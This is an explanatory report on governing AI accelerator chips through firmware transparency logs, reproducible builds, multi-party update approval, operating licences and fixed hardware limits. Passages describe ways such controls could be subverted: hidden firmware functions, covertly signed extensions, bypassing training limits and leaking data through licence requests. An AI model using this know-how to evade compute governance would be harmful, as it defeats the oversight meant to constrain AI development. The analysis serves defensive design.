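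Sigstore is a service for signing open-source software. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a scheme in which each user's program requests co-signatures from several witnesses and rejects an entry if any witness has a different tree head. An attacker who controls the user's network could block a witness with a different tree head. A chip that required a fixed number of co-signatures inside the update would avoid this weakness.

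#### Server and GPU firmware

Microsoft lists firmware updates among the uses of its Signing Transparency service, but the service so far covers four of the company's cloud products, including the log itself. When announcing the service's preview, Microsoft mentioned Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, as one project that could help extend the approach to firmware and hardware. Anyone can check the log's receipts without contacting the company. The log's signing key stays inside a protected processor, so even Microsoft's staff should be unable to take it.

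IOActive's outside security review, *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency* (2025), found one medium-risk problem, which Microsoft fixed before the review ended. IOActive adds that some of the guarantees depend on the hardware and on secrets in the system. A foreign government would probably also want witnesses outside Microsoft.

The Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes updates from many makers of computers and components, is a more direct precedent. transparency.dev lists it among the logs that an early network of witnesses followed. NVIDIA's nearest equivalent for its GPUs is its service for expected hashes, which has no public witnesses.

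### From the hash to the code

People can use a public log to check that everyone got the same file, but the entry is only a hash, which doesn't show what the code does. Someone has to read the code to find a function that acts only on certain chips.

Reading source code is much easier than analysing a binary file, but the reader needs to know that the code matches the firmware. A reproducible build lets anyone turn the published source code into exactly the released firmware. The maker publishes the code, the exact versions of its tools and the build settings. An outsider builds the firmware, hashes it and compares the hash with the one in the log. The comparison has to leave out the maker's signature, which nobody else can produce.

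Hof and Carle point out that this also helps to assign blame. If the rebuilt file differs from the official version, whoever compiled the official version has to explain why. If the two are identical and contain a backdoor, the backdoor is in the source code, and the signature on that code identifies the person who submitted it.

Neither reproducible builds nor logs are enough on their own. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn note that a reproducible build does not stop a maker from giving one group of users different source code. With a log but no reproducible builds, everyone gets the same file, but it may not match the published source code.

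AI chips are a long way from this standard. Petrie and Aarne say accelerator designs are generally proprietary, and much of NVIDIA's firmware is available only in binary form. In a paper on the confidential computing mode of NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu (2026) names the lack of public specifications as the first obstacle for researchers. Even with the source code, an outsider who doesn't know what a hardware register does may be unable to tell whether a line of code that writes to it is harmless.

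Confidential audits are a partial substitute for a public log. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, launched S.A.F.E., a scheme in which approved outside firms review firmware and publish reports. It added specific security requirements for devices in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains* describes a short report from the reviewer that includes the hash of the firmware version, which a user can compare with the hash their own device reports. The report then works as a second signature, but a buyer still has to trust the reviewer, and a Chinese buyer is unlikely to trust an American firm chosen by an American maker.

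Publishing the source code does not guarantee that anyone will notice a dormant function. In early 2024, someone put a backdoor in two official releases of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. They hid the harmful code in test files and a build script that anyone could download. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. A log would have recorded both releases, and rebuilding them from the published files would have reproduced the backdoor.

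Logging would still have some value after such a discovery. The maker could not deny having released the file or replace it with a clean one. Owners could compare the hash with their old attestation reports to work out which chips had run the code and for how long.

### Delayed disclosure

Makers sometimes have a good reason not to publish code immediately. If an update repairs a security hole, attackers can compare the old and new code, find the hole and use it against owners who have not yet updated. If an update improves a location check, smugglers can study the code to learn how to fool the check.

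Under delayed disclosure, the maker logs the firmware's hash at release and publishes the code by a fixed deadline. The hash commits the maker to one file, so anyone can later check that the published code produces the same hash. Everyone can also see if the deadline passes without publication. Apple promises to publish its server software within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner, according to Apple's text as reposted on ComputerBase.

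A ninety-day delay before publishing the code may be too long for governance firmware. If each release expires after three months, as in the previous section's example, outsiders would get the code at about the time the chips stopped using it. A hidden function could operate for the whole period, and the next release could contain a new one. A two-week delay would leave more time for scrutiny, but owners would have to install security fixes faster.

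The need to keep information from smugglers only partly justifies secret firmware, because much of that information can stay off the chip. The rules for judging whether the delay in a location ping is suspicious run on the server, so the regulator can keep them secret and still publish the firmware. Code that detects physical tampering is harder to publish safely, because it has to run on the chip and an attacker could learn from it which changes go unnoticed.

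For code like that, inspectors from several countries could read the source confidentially before the release and confirm that it produces the logged hash. They would see security fixes before the public did, so one of them might tell their own intelligence service about the flaw being fixed. But inspectors working for rival governments would have a chance to find a hidden function before it reached any chip.

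## How can a chip require several parties to approve an update, and what if they disagree?

If a chip needs only its maker's signature to accept an update, inspectors who find a hidden function before release can warn owners but can't stop chips from running it. They could if the chip also required their signatures. Under *k*-of-*n* approval, an update needs valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties, called approvers. If five governments are approvers and *k* is four, no government can approve an update alone, even if it can give orders to the chip's maker.

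### How the chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne describe the check in about 20 lines of pseudocode. Its inputs are the firmware file, a list of signatures with each signer's name, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number *k*.

1. The chip computes the firmware's 256-bit hash.
2. It creates an empty set for the names of approvers whose signatures pass.
3. It takes the next signature on the list. If the signer's name isn't in the table, it skips the signature.
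4. If the name is already in the set, it also skips the signature. Otherwise one approver could submit the same signature four times.
5. It looks up the approver's public key and checks the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, the chip adds the name to the set.
6. As soon as the set contains *k* names, it accepts the update.
7. If the list ends before that, it rejects the update.

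Suppose *k* is four and the approvers are A, B, C, D and E. A file arrives with two signatures from A, one from an outsider, one that C made for a different file, and one each from B, D and E. The chip counts A, B, D and E and accepts the update. Without E's signature, it would have counted only three approvers and rejected the update.

The check is reliable only if the table of signers is correct. Aarne and Petrie would put the approvers' public keys into the flexHEG processor during assembly. The pseudocode checks for duplicate names but not duplicate keys, so a party listed under two names with the same key would count twice. The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, avoids this by identifying each key by its hash.

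The signatures also protect only what is in the hashed file. If the version number or expiry date were outside it, someone could change them on firmware that the approvers had already signed. Like a log check, the signature count has to run in code that the maker can't replace alone.

### Separate signatures or one joint signature

Approvers can instead jointly produce a single threshold signature. Each holds a share of one private key, and any *k* shares are enough to sign. For a 2-of-3 rule, the private key *d* can be the value at *x* = 0 of a line, *f*(*x*) = *d* + *ax*, where *a* is random and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The approvers receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two points determine the line, so the holders of *f*(1) and *f*(2) could compute *d* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2). A single point reveals nothing about *d*. For larger *k*, the line becomes a curve that *k* points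 determine. In practice, the approvers combine partial signatures, so nobody has to reconstruct *d*.

The chip then needs only one public key and its ordinary signature check. But it can't tell whether four approvers made the signature or one party with a full copy of the private key did. The approvers can generate their shares of the private key jointly so that no full copy ever exists, but the chip can't confirm that they did.

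With separate signatures, anyone who has the update file can see who approved it, whereas a threshold signature shows only that enough approvers took part. This secrecy could protect a small state from retaliation for its vote, but after a harmful update every approver could deny having signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is trivial to prove a party signed an update if you can show its signature. Proving that a party did not sign would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

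*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) uses a method between the two. Each signer has its own complete key, and a protocol combines their signatures into one that is almost as short as an ordinary signature. If some signers are offline or refuse to sign, the combined signature records their absence.

For a handful of governments, separate signatures are the better choice because they leave a clear record of who approved each update. Combining the signatures into one would save very little space with five signers, though it saves a lot with thousands. Four separate signatures take about 18.5 kilobytes in the largest format in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification for the open-source root of trust.

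### Existing practice

The Update Framework gives each signing role its own keys and its own threshold. The "root" role names the keys that the other roles may use, and the "targets" role approves the files that devices install. If attackers steal fewer root keys than the threshold, the developers can replace the stolen keys in the normal way. If they steal enough to meet the threshold, the specification advises assuming they have already taken over the affected machines and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

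The thresholds in use can be low. Foundries.io, which manages updates for connected devices, requires one signature by default for the root role and two for production files, according to its manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. If one company holds all the keys, a higher threshold protects it against key theft but not against a government order.

CHAINIAC spreads approval across organisations. A minimum number of developers must read and sign the source code. Independent witness servers then check the signatures, and some also compile the code and compare the result with the released file. If enough witnesses agree, they collectively sign the release and add it to a public log. In a test with more than a hundred witness servers, the process took an average of five minutes per Debian package. Nikitin and colleagues add that a company could show its source code only to the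 servers that compile it, under a confidentiality agreement. That would suit a chipmaker that keeps its firmware secret.

The project grew out of a tool that the same team released after the San Bernardino shooting. CyberScoop explains that with this tool, an iPhone would refuse even an update made under a secret court order unless enough independent witnesses had signed it. The witnesses check where the code came from and whether it matches the released file, but they do not judge whether it is harmful, which is a government approver's main task.

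The closest existing check to k-of-n approval on an AI chip is in Caliptra, whose intended uses include GPUs and other accelerators. Both the chip's vendor and its owner must sign the firmware. At start-up, read-only code compares both parties' public keys with hashes in the chip's fuses, checks that the vendor's key has not been revoked, and verifies both signatures. It then checks the code's hashes and the version number. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* describes a similar pair of signatures for the chip's other firmware.

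This is a 2-of-2 rule, so the owner has a veto. A maker under secret orders could not get a targeted update onto the chip unless the owner signed it. But CHIPS Alliance makes the owner's check optional. If the owner's fuse is blank, the chip has no stored hash to compare with the owner key in the file, so the second signature is little evidence that the owner approved the update.

A mandate could conflict with this arrangement because an owner who can refuse a hidden function can also refuse a new restriction. Giving the second signature to a regulator would prevent the owner from blocking restrictions, but the owner would also lose the power to block hidden functions.

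### Forging and blocking

An attacker needs *k* private keys to forge an update. If *r* of the *n* approvers refuse to sign an update, *n* − *r* can still sign, and the update fails if *n* − *r* is less than *k*. Blocking an update therefore takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs "at least n-k votes" to block new rules alone, where *k* of *n* votes are needed to approve them. This is one vote too few. Under a 4-of-5 rule, their formula gives one, but if one approver refuses, the other four can still pass the update. Under a 3-of-3 rule, it gives zero, although blocking an update takes one refusal. The error matters most in negotiations over weighted votes. If there are 100 votes and an update needs 67, a state needs 34 votes for a veto, but the formula gives 33.

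| Rule | Keys needed to forge | Refusals needed to block | Keys that can be lost without stopping updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The number of keys needed to forge an update and the number of refusals needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of approvers. With a fixed group of approvers, each extra key that a forger needs therefore reduces the number of refusals needed to block an update by one. Adding approvers can improve protection against both forging and blocking, but only if the new approvers are independent of the old ones. For example, under a 3-of-3 rule, three keys can forge an update and one refusal can block it, while a 4-of-5 rule raises those numbers to four and two.

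### When one state controls several approvers

Suppose the approvers under a 4-of-5 rule are the issuing state's security agency, its chipmaker and three foreign governments. The issuing state can order the agency and the chipmaker to sign, so it needs only two of the three foreign signatures to approve an update. It can also block any update on its own, because two refusals are enough.

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a state that can compel *c* approvers needs *k* − *c* more signatures to pass an update, and it has a veto if *c* is at least *n* − *k* + 1. If the rule is 3-of-3 and the approvers are the agency, the chipmaker and one foreign government, the issuing state still needs the foreign government's signature, so the rule works like 2-of-2. If the third approver were instead an auditing firm in the issuing state, that state could probably get all three signatures by itself.

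Reducing the number of keys a state must steal from four to two can weaken protection by much more than half. Suppose the issuing state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any particular key, and the thefts are independent. If it had to steal four of five keys, its chance would be about 1 in 33,000. If it already controls two of the approvers and needs only two of the other three keys, its chance rises to about 1 in 140. Real thefts would be less independent, since several governments might store their keys in the same type of device.

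One solution is to require the maker's signature without counting it towards *k*. The maker knows best whether the code works on its chip, but its approval is weak evidence of what foreign governments think of the code. The mandate should also account for who could compel each approver. A foreign approver that keeps its key in a data centre run by a company from the issuing state may be less independent than it looks.

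### The flexHEG basic configuration

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an early version of the flexHEG proposal, suggested k-of-n approval for every update, with a new update required about every three months. Aarne and Petrie later described a "basic configuration" that treats changes and extensions differently:

- All approvers have to sign any change to the firmware.
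- Each release expires after a fixed time, for example three months.
- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current release.

Suppose the approvers are states A, B and C, and release 6 expires on 31 March. A and C want a lower limit on training runs, but B refuses to sign it, so the new limit fails. A and C can still extend release 6 to 30 June, which keeps everyone's chips working under the old limit while talks continue.

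Aarne and Petrie chose to require unanimous approval because they expect major states to insist on a veto. Under a supermajority rule, the other approvers could work together to slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, or force the leading AI state to share its technology. Some states might still accept a supermajority rule as protection against one state becoming too powerful, especially if they couldn't predict which state the others would turn against.

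The drawback of requiring unanimity is that a new rule passes only if the approver most willing to take risks agrees. A larger group is likely to include a more risk-tolerant member and will probably take longer to decide. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small group of major states or blocs, with smaller states acting together as one approver. Such a bloc could use a threshold signature internally, so that the chip checks one signature for the whole bloc while the members vote under their own rule.

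Requiring all approvers to agree doesn't protect those outside the group. The approvers could agree to restrict chips in a country that has no vote, or to give all their intelligence services access to customers' data. A public log would help expose such an update, but the chip would still accept it because it would have every required signature.

### Different thresholds for different changes

Requiring every signature for every change would make routine adjustments very slow. Petrie and Aarne suggest asking for more signatures when a change could do more harm. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within an agreed range might need a smaller majority. With five approvers, a mandate could require:

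- five signatures for new code;
- four to move a training limit between 10^25 and 10^26 operations;
- three to extend the current release.

The chip has to enforce these categories itself rather than rely on a label in the file. It could store the training limit in a separate data file, read it as a number and reject any value outside an allowed range. The range would be in the main firmware, so changing it would take all five signatures.

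A range has to be narrow enough that no permitted value is dangerous. If it included zero, four approvers could effectively switch off everyone's training. A file that set different limits for different chip identifiers could single out one customer, so the format should allow only one value for every chip of the same model.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes a similar arrangement, in which a root file sets a separate signature threshold for each role, so splitting approval by type of change is fairly ordinary engineering. Deciding which type a change belongs to is harder. A chip can check whether a number is within a range, but it can't determine whether new code repairs a bug or adds surveillance, so all new code would need the highest threshold, even urgent repairs.

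### Deadlock and hostage-taking

If firmware expires and the approvers can't agree on the next release, every chip locks down. An approver could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others made concessions, and its bargaining power would grow as the deadline approached. Extensions reduce the danger, but how much depends on how many signatures an extension needs. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

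| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can make the firmware expire | Who can secretly extend it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one approver |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | Only all three together |

No setting prevents both abuses. Aarne and Petrie note that under the 2-of-3 rule, two approvers could together make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this leverage if the two used it to demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or higher safety standards.

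Extensions also favour whoever prefers the current rules. In the training-limit example, B can refuse the new limit every quarter. A and C must then either extend the old limit or let their own chips stop along with B's. Capping the number of extensions would put pressure on B to compromise, but it would also let one approver again threaten to stop everyone's chips by withholding approval.

Another option is to accept the veto. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could think AI development should continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders, because a disaster could affect the whole world. The veto would be more acceptable if it covered only chips for AI research and development, while chips that run hospitals or power grids operated under rules that don't expire. The parties would then need a reliable way to stop anyone from moving research onto the other chips.

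### A secretly signed extension

Suppose A, B and C all sign release 7, which restricts training more tightly than release 6, but an extension needs only one signature. A secretly signs an extension for release 6 and uses it in some of its own data centres. The chips there have never installed release 7, so their minimum version is still 6 and anti-rollback protection doesn't block it. They also can't detect that release 7 exists, so A can keep following the old rules there while B and C follow the new ones.

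Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies, which can be combined:

**Extensions can require more signatures.** If a change needs *k* of *n* approvers to sign and an extension needs *m*, at least *k* + *m* − *n* approvers have to sign both. If changes must be unanimous, A would need one accomplice with 2-of-3 extensions and two with 3-of-5 extensions. But a higher threshold makes it easier for a group to block an honest extension.

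**Chips could attest to their firmware version.** B and C could then demand proof that A's chips run release 7. As with any attestation, this would not cover chips that A falsely claimed to have lost.

**The signing device could prevent double signing.** Each approver's private key would be inside a flexHEG processor that numbers or timestamps every signature and refuses to sign conflicting approvals. If approver A's device gave number 41 to release 7 and number 42 to a secret extension, the next signature A published would be number 43, and the gap would be visible. A would have to stop using the device, explain the gap or break the device. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Everyone would also need confidence that A had no copy of its key outside the device.

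The public log described in the previous section could also help. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in a witnessed log, B and C would quickly find out about it, but A's chips would still run release 6 until the extension expired.

### An approver that has bypassed its own chips

The most dangerous case is an approver that can bypass the controls on its own chips. Suppose A finds a flaw that lets it ignore the training limit, and then refuses every new release. If B and C can't extend the current release, their chips stop working while A's keep running. Aarne and Petrie cite this danger as a reason to allow extensions.

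If extensions need approval from only two of the three parties, B and C can keep their chips running, but they are still at a disadvantage. A can veto the repair that would close the flaw on any chips it hasn't yet altered, as well as any release that would free B and C from the training limit. B and C would then have to defeat the controls on their own chips or find other chips, and either could take months.

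Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would cheat. Continued cooperation has a value of 1. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth *W*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *D*, and the cheater wins with probability *p* if no catastrophe happens. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating pays if

*W*(1 − *D*)*p* > 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, the cheater needs more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. With *W* = 2, it needs about 56 per cent. A veto over rivals' repairs would raise *p*, though the model doesn't estimate by how much. The result also depends on *W* and *D*, which nobody can measure, so their values are guesses. Aarne and Petrie nonetheless conclude that bypassing enforced rules could bring a larger advantage than breaking an agreement that relies only on verification, because the rivals' chips would still be following the rules.

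A 4-of-5 rule for changes would let the other four states outvote the cheater and repair the flaw. But it would also let four states approve a harmful update over an honest state's objection. The chip can detect that a signature is missing in both cases, but not why.

### Urgent security fixes

An honest approver can also leave chips exposed by taking too long. Suppose each of five approvers has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its review within a week, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the chance that enough reviews finish in time is 59 per cent (0.9^5). Requiring only four signatures raises it to 92 per cent, because one slow reviewer can no longer hold up the update, and requiring three raises it to 99 per cent.

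AI could make delays in approving a repair more dangerous by speeding up the search for flaws. If an AI model needed, say, 60 hours to find a flaw, an attacker could run five searches in a row during a two-week (336-hour) approval process, or many at once. Approvers can also use AI to review a repair faster, but a government may still need time to decide whether it trusts the result.

Part of the review is easy to automate. CHAINIAC's servers needed only minutes to confirm that a Debian package matched its source code. Hof and Carle leave this comparison until after the release, so that a package that takes long to compile doesn't delay an update. This is reasonable for ordinary software, but for governance firmware it would let a harmful file run before anyone had checked it.

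A mandate could instead create a separate emergency route. For example, three of five approvers could sign a repair that expires after 14 days unless all five confirm it. The repair would have to appear in the public log, and it should not raise the chip's minimum version, so that owners could return to the previous release if the approvers rejected it. This would speed up legitimate repairs, but three colluding approvers would have two weeks to copy data or permanently damage chips, and the repair's expiry would not undo that harm.

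Agreeing on some emergency measures in advance would be safer. The firmware could include switches that let three approvers turn off individual functions, such as remote changes to settings. If someone discovered a flaw in one of those functions, the approvers could turn it off within hours and write a proper repair later. This wouldn't work for a function that the chip needs, such as the signature check. The switches would also have to exclude anything that enforces the agreement, or three approvers could claim an emergency to lift the training limit.

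### Signature schemes that outlast the chip

An update may not be able to fix a weak signature check, because the check runs in permanent code and an attacker who can forge signatures can also send updates. A chip sold in 2027 might still be in use in the mid-2030s, so its signature scheme has to resist attacks that nobody knows about today.

The expected threat is a large quantum computer, which could work out a private key from the public key in widely used schemes such as RSA and ECDSA. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures, and add that AI could speed up the development of quantum computers. But a quantum-resistant scheme may still fail against ordinary computers. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant standards, with an attack that took a weekend on a laptop.

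NIST left Rainbow out when it announced its first selections that July. If a chipmaker had already made Rainbow the only signature scheme in the read-only code of a million accelerators, neither the chipmaker nor the approvers could have removed it from those chips.

k-of-n approval offers no protection here if all approvers use the same scheme. An attacker who can derive one private key from its public key can do the same for all five. The hash function is another shared weakness. If someone could construct two files with the same hash, the approvers might sign a harmless one and the chip would accept the other. The attackers behind Flame used this trick with a certificate.

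The usual defence is to require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both schemes. Caliptra supports this by pairing ECDSA with one of two quantum-resistant schemes, LMS or ML-DSA. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes another open-source root of trust, which combines ECDSA with SLH-DSA. An older version of the design used only RSA.

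ML-DSA is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS and SLH-DSA depend only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer. However, SLH-DSA signatures are large, and an LMS key can make only a limited number of signatures. Using one of an LMS key's internal one-time keys twice could also let an attacker forge signatures.

In the version CHIPS Alliance chose, each LMS key can sign 32,768 (2^15) times. Caliptra accepts up to 32 such keys from the vendor, for a total of about a million signatures, which is more than enough even for daily firmware releases.

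Keys can also be lost or stolen even if the scheme itself stays secure. Caliptra has fuses that revoke individual vendor keys, and the older OpenTitan design could store eight keys and permanently invalidate any of them. Under a 3-of-3 rule, losing one key with no replacement prevents any further firmware changes, though the other two approvers could keep extending the last release. A 4-of-5 rule still works after one key is lost, but not after two. Petrie and colleagues list stolen and deleted keys among the problems that flexHEG's designers still have to solve. Replacing a key also means changing the list of approvers, which raises its own political questions.

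### Who signs the licences

k-of-n approval for updates achieves little if one party can stop the same chips another way. In August 2026 Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, proposed a system in which people affected by an AI agent decide together how much computing power it gets. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and a formula turns their contributions into a decision. If they approve the agent, the chip receives a signed licence for a set amount of work.

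Chandra and colleagues argue that whoever holds the key that signs these licences is the real governing authority. They consider custody of the key a basic assumption about trust, not a technical detail. The keyholder could stop the chip by refusing to sign even if the people had voted for the agent, or could sign a licence that the people had rejected. They suggest dividing the key among representatives of those affected, or giving it to a regulator or an independent custodian.

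The operating licences described earlier need a signing threshold for the same reason. Even if five states controlled updates under a 4-of-5 rule, a state that alone signed the licences could shut down a rival's data centres by refusing to renew their licences.

Update keys are even more powerful, because new firmware could replace the stored licence key or remove the licence check. A group that controls only the licences depends on whoever controls the updates to leave the check in place.

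Keys that sign licences are harder to protect than keys that sign updates because they are in constant use. The Update Framework forbids using automated, online keys to approve files that devices install. An approver can keep its update key offline and take it out for each release, but it can't easily do the same for licences. If 100,000 chips need a new licence every three months, it must sign 400,000 licences a year. At that rate, an LMS key of the size in Caliptra would run out of signatures in about 30 days. Approvers could instead sign one list that covers thousands of licences, just as a log's root covers many entries. They would need far fewer signatures and could keep their keys offline. However, a dispute over one customer could delay the licences of everyone else on the list.

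## Can a chip be built to refuse some updates for good?

Approvers offer no protection if enough of them agree to a harmful update, or if one state can make enough of them sign. A chip could instead refuse certain updates no matter who signs them. Petrie and Aarne point out that this design requires a structure no update can modify, and that it deliberately gives up some power to enforce later rules.

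The four main designs are listed here from most to least flexible. A rule about future rules limits what later updates may contain. A baseline ruleset keeps a fixed set of uses available whatever happens to the rest of the firmware. A ratchet accepts new rules only if they permit everything the old ones did. A fixed-function chip accepts no updates.

| Design | Location of the limit | What enforces it | Protection from surveillance | Protection from disablement | Later treaty functions it rules out |
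|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about future rules | Permanent code that checks updates | That code, or an outside verifier | Only from forms the rule describes | Only from forms the rule describes | Those the rule forbids |
| Baseline ruleset | Read-only memory, with enough firmware to run the chip | Start-up code that falls back to it | Only while the chip runs the baseline | For uses within the baseline | Limits on those uses |
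| Ratchet | Current rules in protected memory, comparison in permanent code | The comparison, or the owner's right to refuse updates | Little, unless reporting counts as a restriction | From new restrictions in the rules | New limits, licences and compulsory reports |
| Fixed functions | Circuits and read-only memory | The lack of any way to load new code | From anything not built in | From anything not built in | Everything not built in |

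### Rules about future rules

In Petrie and Aarne's update process, an update can change how the chip accepts later updates. A lasting limit on future updates therefore has to be in the permanent part of the update check. If it were in replaceable code, it would last only until someone signed a release without it.

Something similar exists for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. *Specification is Law* (Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that lets a contract's code change while its specification stays fixed. For a simple wallet, the specification requires a withdrawal to reduce the user's balance by the amount withdrawn and leave all other balances unchanged. A verifier tries to prove that each new version meets the specification, and the system installs only versions that pass. The prototype rejected a version that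 let a user withdraw the same money repeatedly. Attackers had used a similar bug to steal more than $53 million.

Doing this for chip firmware would be harder. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. A verifier can still prove things about particular programs, but this can take a lot of computing, which is why Antonino and colleagues run theirs outside the blockchain. If a chip relied on an outside verifier's signature, the verifier would become another approver. The maker could instead send a proof with each update for the chip to check, since checking a proof takes much less work than finding one.

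A proof also covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification required only that location replies have valid signatures, firmware could hide messages in those signatures, as described earlier, and still pass.

### "No update may disadvantage one state"

Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define neutrality between states precisely enough for a chip to enforce. One possible rule would require firmware to treat any given workload the same way on every chip. This would forbid an update that shuts down a list of chips. But it would allow an update that slows down a model design used mainly in one country, because the update would slow that design on every chip.

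Another approach would be for the chip to refuse any update that affects states unequally. The chip would need data on who owns the world's other chips, what they use them for and how much a restriction would harm them. Even with that data, the rule would block too much. A limit of 10^26 operations per training run affects only states with enough chips to exceed it, so the rule would block that limit.

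### "Small workloads always run"

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest a baseline ruleset that always allows any computation on a small enough cluster with a slow enough link to the outside. This ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, avoids the problem of defining fairness. Authorities could also sign particular workloads, such as running a model they consider safe, to allow them permanently, but they couldn't withdraw permission if the model later proved dangerous.

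The rule is easy to write down: allow everything if the cluster has at most *N* chips and sends out at most *B* bytes per second. At the rate used earlier, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. But a thousand such clusters working together would need about 23 days, so the rule is useful only if the chips can prevent clusters from combining.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the processor beside each chip encrypts outgoing data so that only the listed members of its cluster can read it. This limits direct cooperation between clusters, but a developer could save a partly trained model and continue training it in a run presented as new. To slow this down, the processors could hold back unexplained data from outside the cluster for three months. Ten successive runs of 10^26 operations could still add up to 10^27 operations, but they would take at least 30 months.

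A developer could also train several networks separately and combine them into one system, each handling different kinds of input. The networks need little communication during training, so a chip can't easily detect that it is training only one part. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller parts to limit the system's intelligence, and suggest setting the thresholds low enough to allow for this.

The owner also needs protection from later updates that might stop small workloads from running. On the H100, replaceable firmware initialises the chip, so an update could disable the chip just by failing to initialise it. To guarantee that small workloads can always run, the chip would need a separate, permanent copy of all the firmware required for useful work, which is far more code than a signature check, and a way for the owner to select that copy.

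It is also difficult to choose a baseline that allows enough uses to protect the owner but not so many that later rules achieve little. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a baseline covering most uses other than AI research and development would make expired firmware less disastrous. Some states might then give up their veto over updates, but major states would probably still refuse to risk being shut out of leading AI research indefinitely.

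### Ratchets

A ratchet is easier to check if its rules are written in a restricted language instead of general code. One such language is Cedar, which is used to write rules about who may do what on a computer system. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a tool translates two sets of rules into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that for a supported part of the language, the tool can decide whether one set permits only what another permits. Testing, by contrast, covers only a finite list of requests.

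Suppose a chip's current rules allow training runs of up to 10^25 operations. The chip would accept an update that raises the limit to 10^26, but not one that also requires a safety test for every run, because the current rules allow a run of 10^24 operations without a test. A ratchet therefore rules out bargains that loosen one limit in return for tightening another.

It also compares only permissions, so new firmware could allow everything the old firmware allowed and also secretly copy the owner's data. Preventing that would require limiting updates to rule files that permanent code interprets.

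Aarne and Petrie describe a simpler version in which nobody forces owners to update, so they install only releases that benefit them. This protects owners from unwelcome functions they know about, but not from one hidden in an attractive release. Owners could also face pressure to update if, for example, chips used for AI development shared advanced models only with chips that can prove they run a later release.

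A treaty could use a ratchet if chips started with very strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI accident after which governments ban all large workloads on new chips, then add exceptions for those they consider safe. But better algorithms could make workloads below the original threshold dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering that threshold.

### Fixed functions

A fixed function is safe for the owner only if it is harmless. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the design mentioned earlier, in which thousands of small circuits each check an operating licence. Their public key is part of the circuit layout, so no update can replace it. This prevents anyone from adding surveillance to the circuits, but whoever signs the licences can stop the chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop for good,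 so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

A location circuit that can't be updated would be much less dangerous, especially if it had no connection to the chip's power, clock or data. But making only the governance function permanent isn't enough, because the maker can add surveillance or a shut-off to any other processor on the chip that still accepts updates. Ruling that out completely would mean giving up all firmware updates, including ordinary repairs.

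### Data diodes

Physical barriers can limit what updated firmware does without limiting the updates themselves. For example, a data diode can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. The chip can receive licences and updates through the fibre, but no firmware can make it send anything back that way.

A diode protects against surveillance only if data can't leave by another route. A data centre that serves customers has to send them answers, and firmware could hide data in that traffic. A diode is more useful for an isolated training cluster, though it doesn't prevent a shut-off.

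Several verification functions would need another channel:

- **Location pings** need a quick signed reply from the chip, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Nobody could carry the reply out by hand in time. Inspectors could instead bring a trusted landmark device into the building or count the chips.
- **Attestation reports and usage totals** can wait. An inspector could enter a fresh random number on site and take away the signed report.
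- **Licences that answer a random number** need about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data per chip in Petrie's main design. In a variant, each circuit instead combines its identifier with a count of the licences it has used, which the licensing body could work out for itself.

A narrow outgoing link would be more convenient, but could still leak a lot of data from a large site. Encrypted data looks just like the random numbers in a licence request. If 100,000 chips each sent one false request of 10 kilobytes a day, they would leak a gigabyte a day. At that rate, they could copy out a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, in 200 days.

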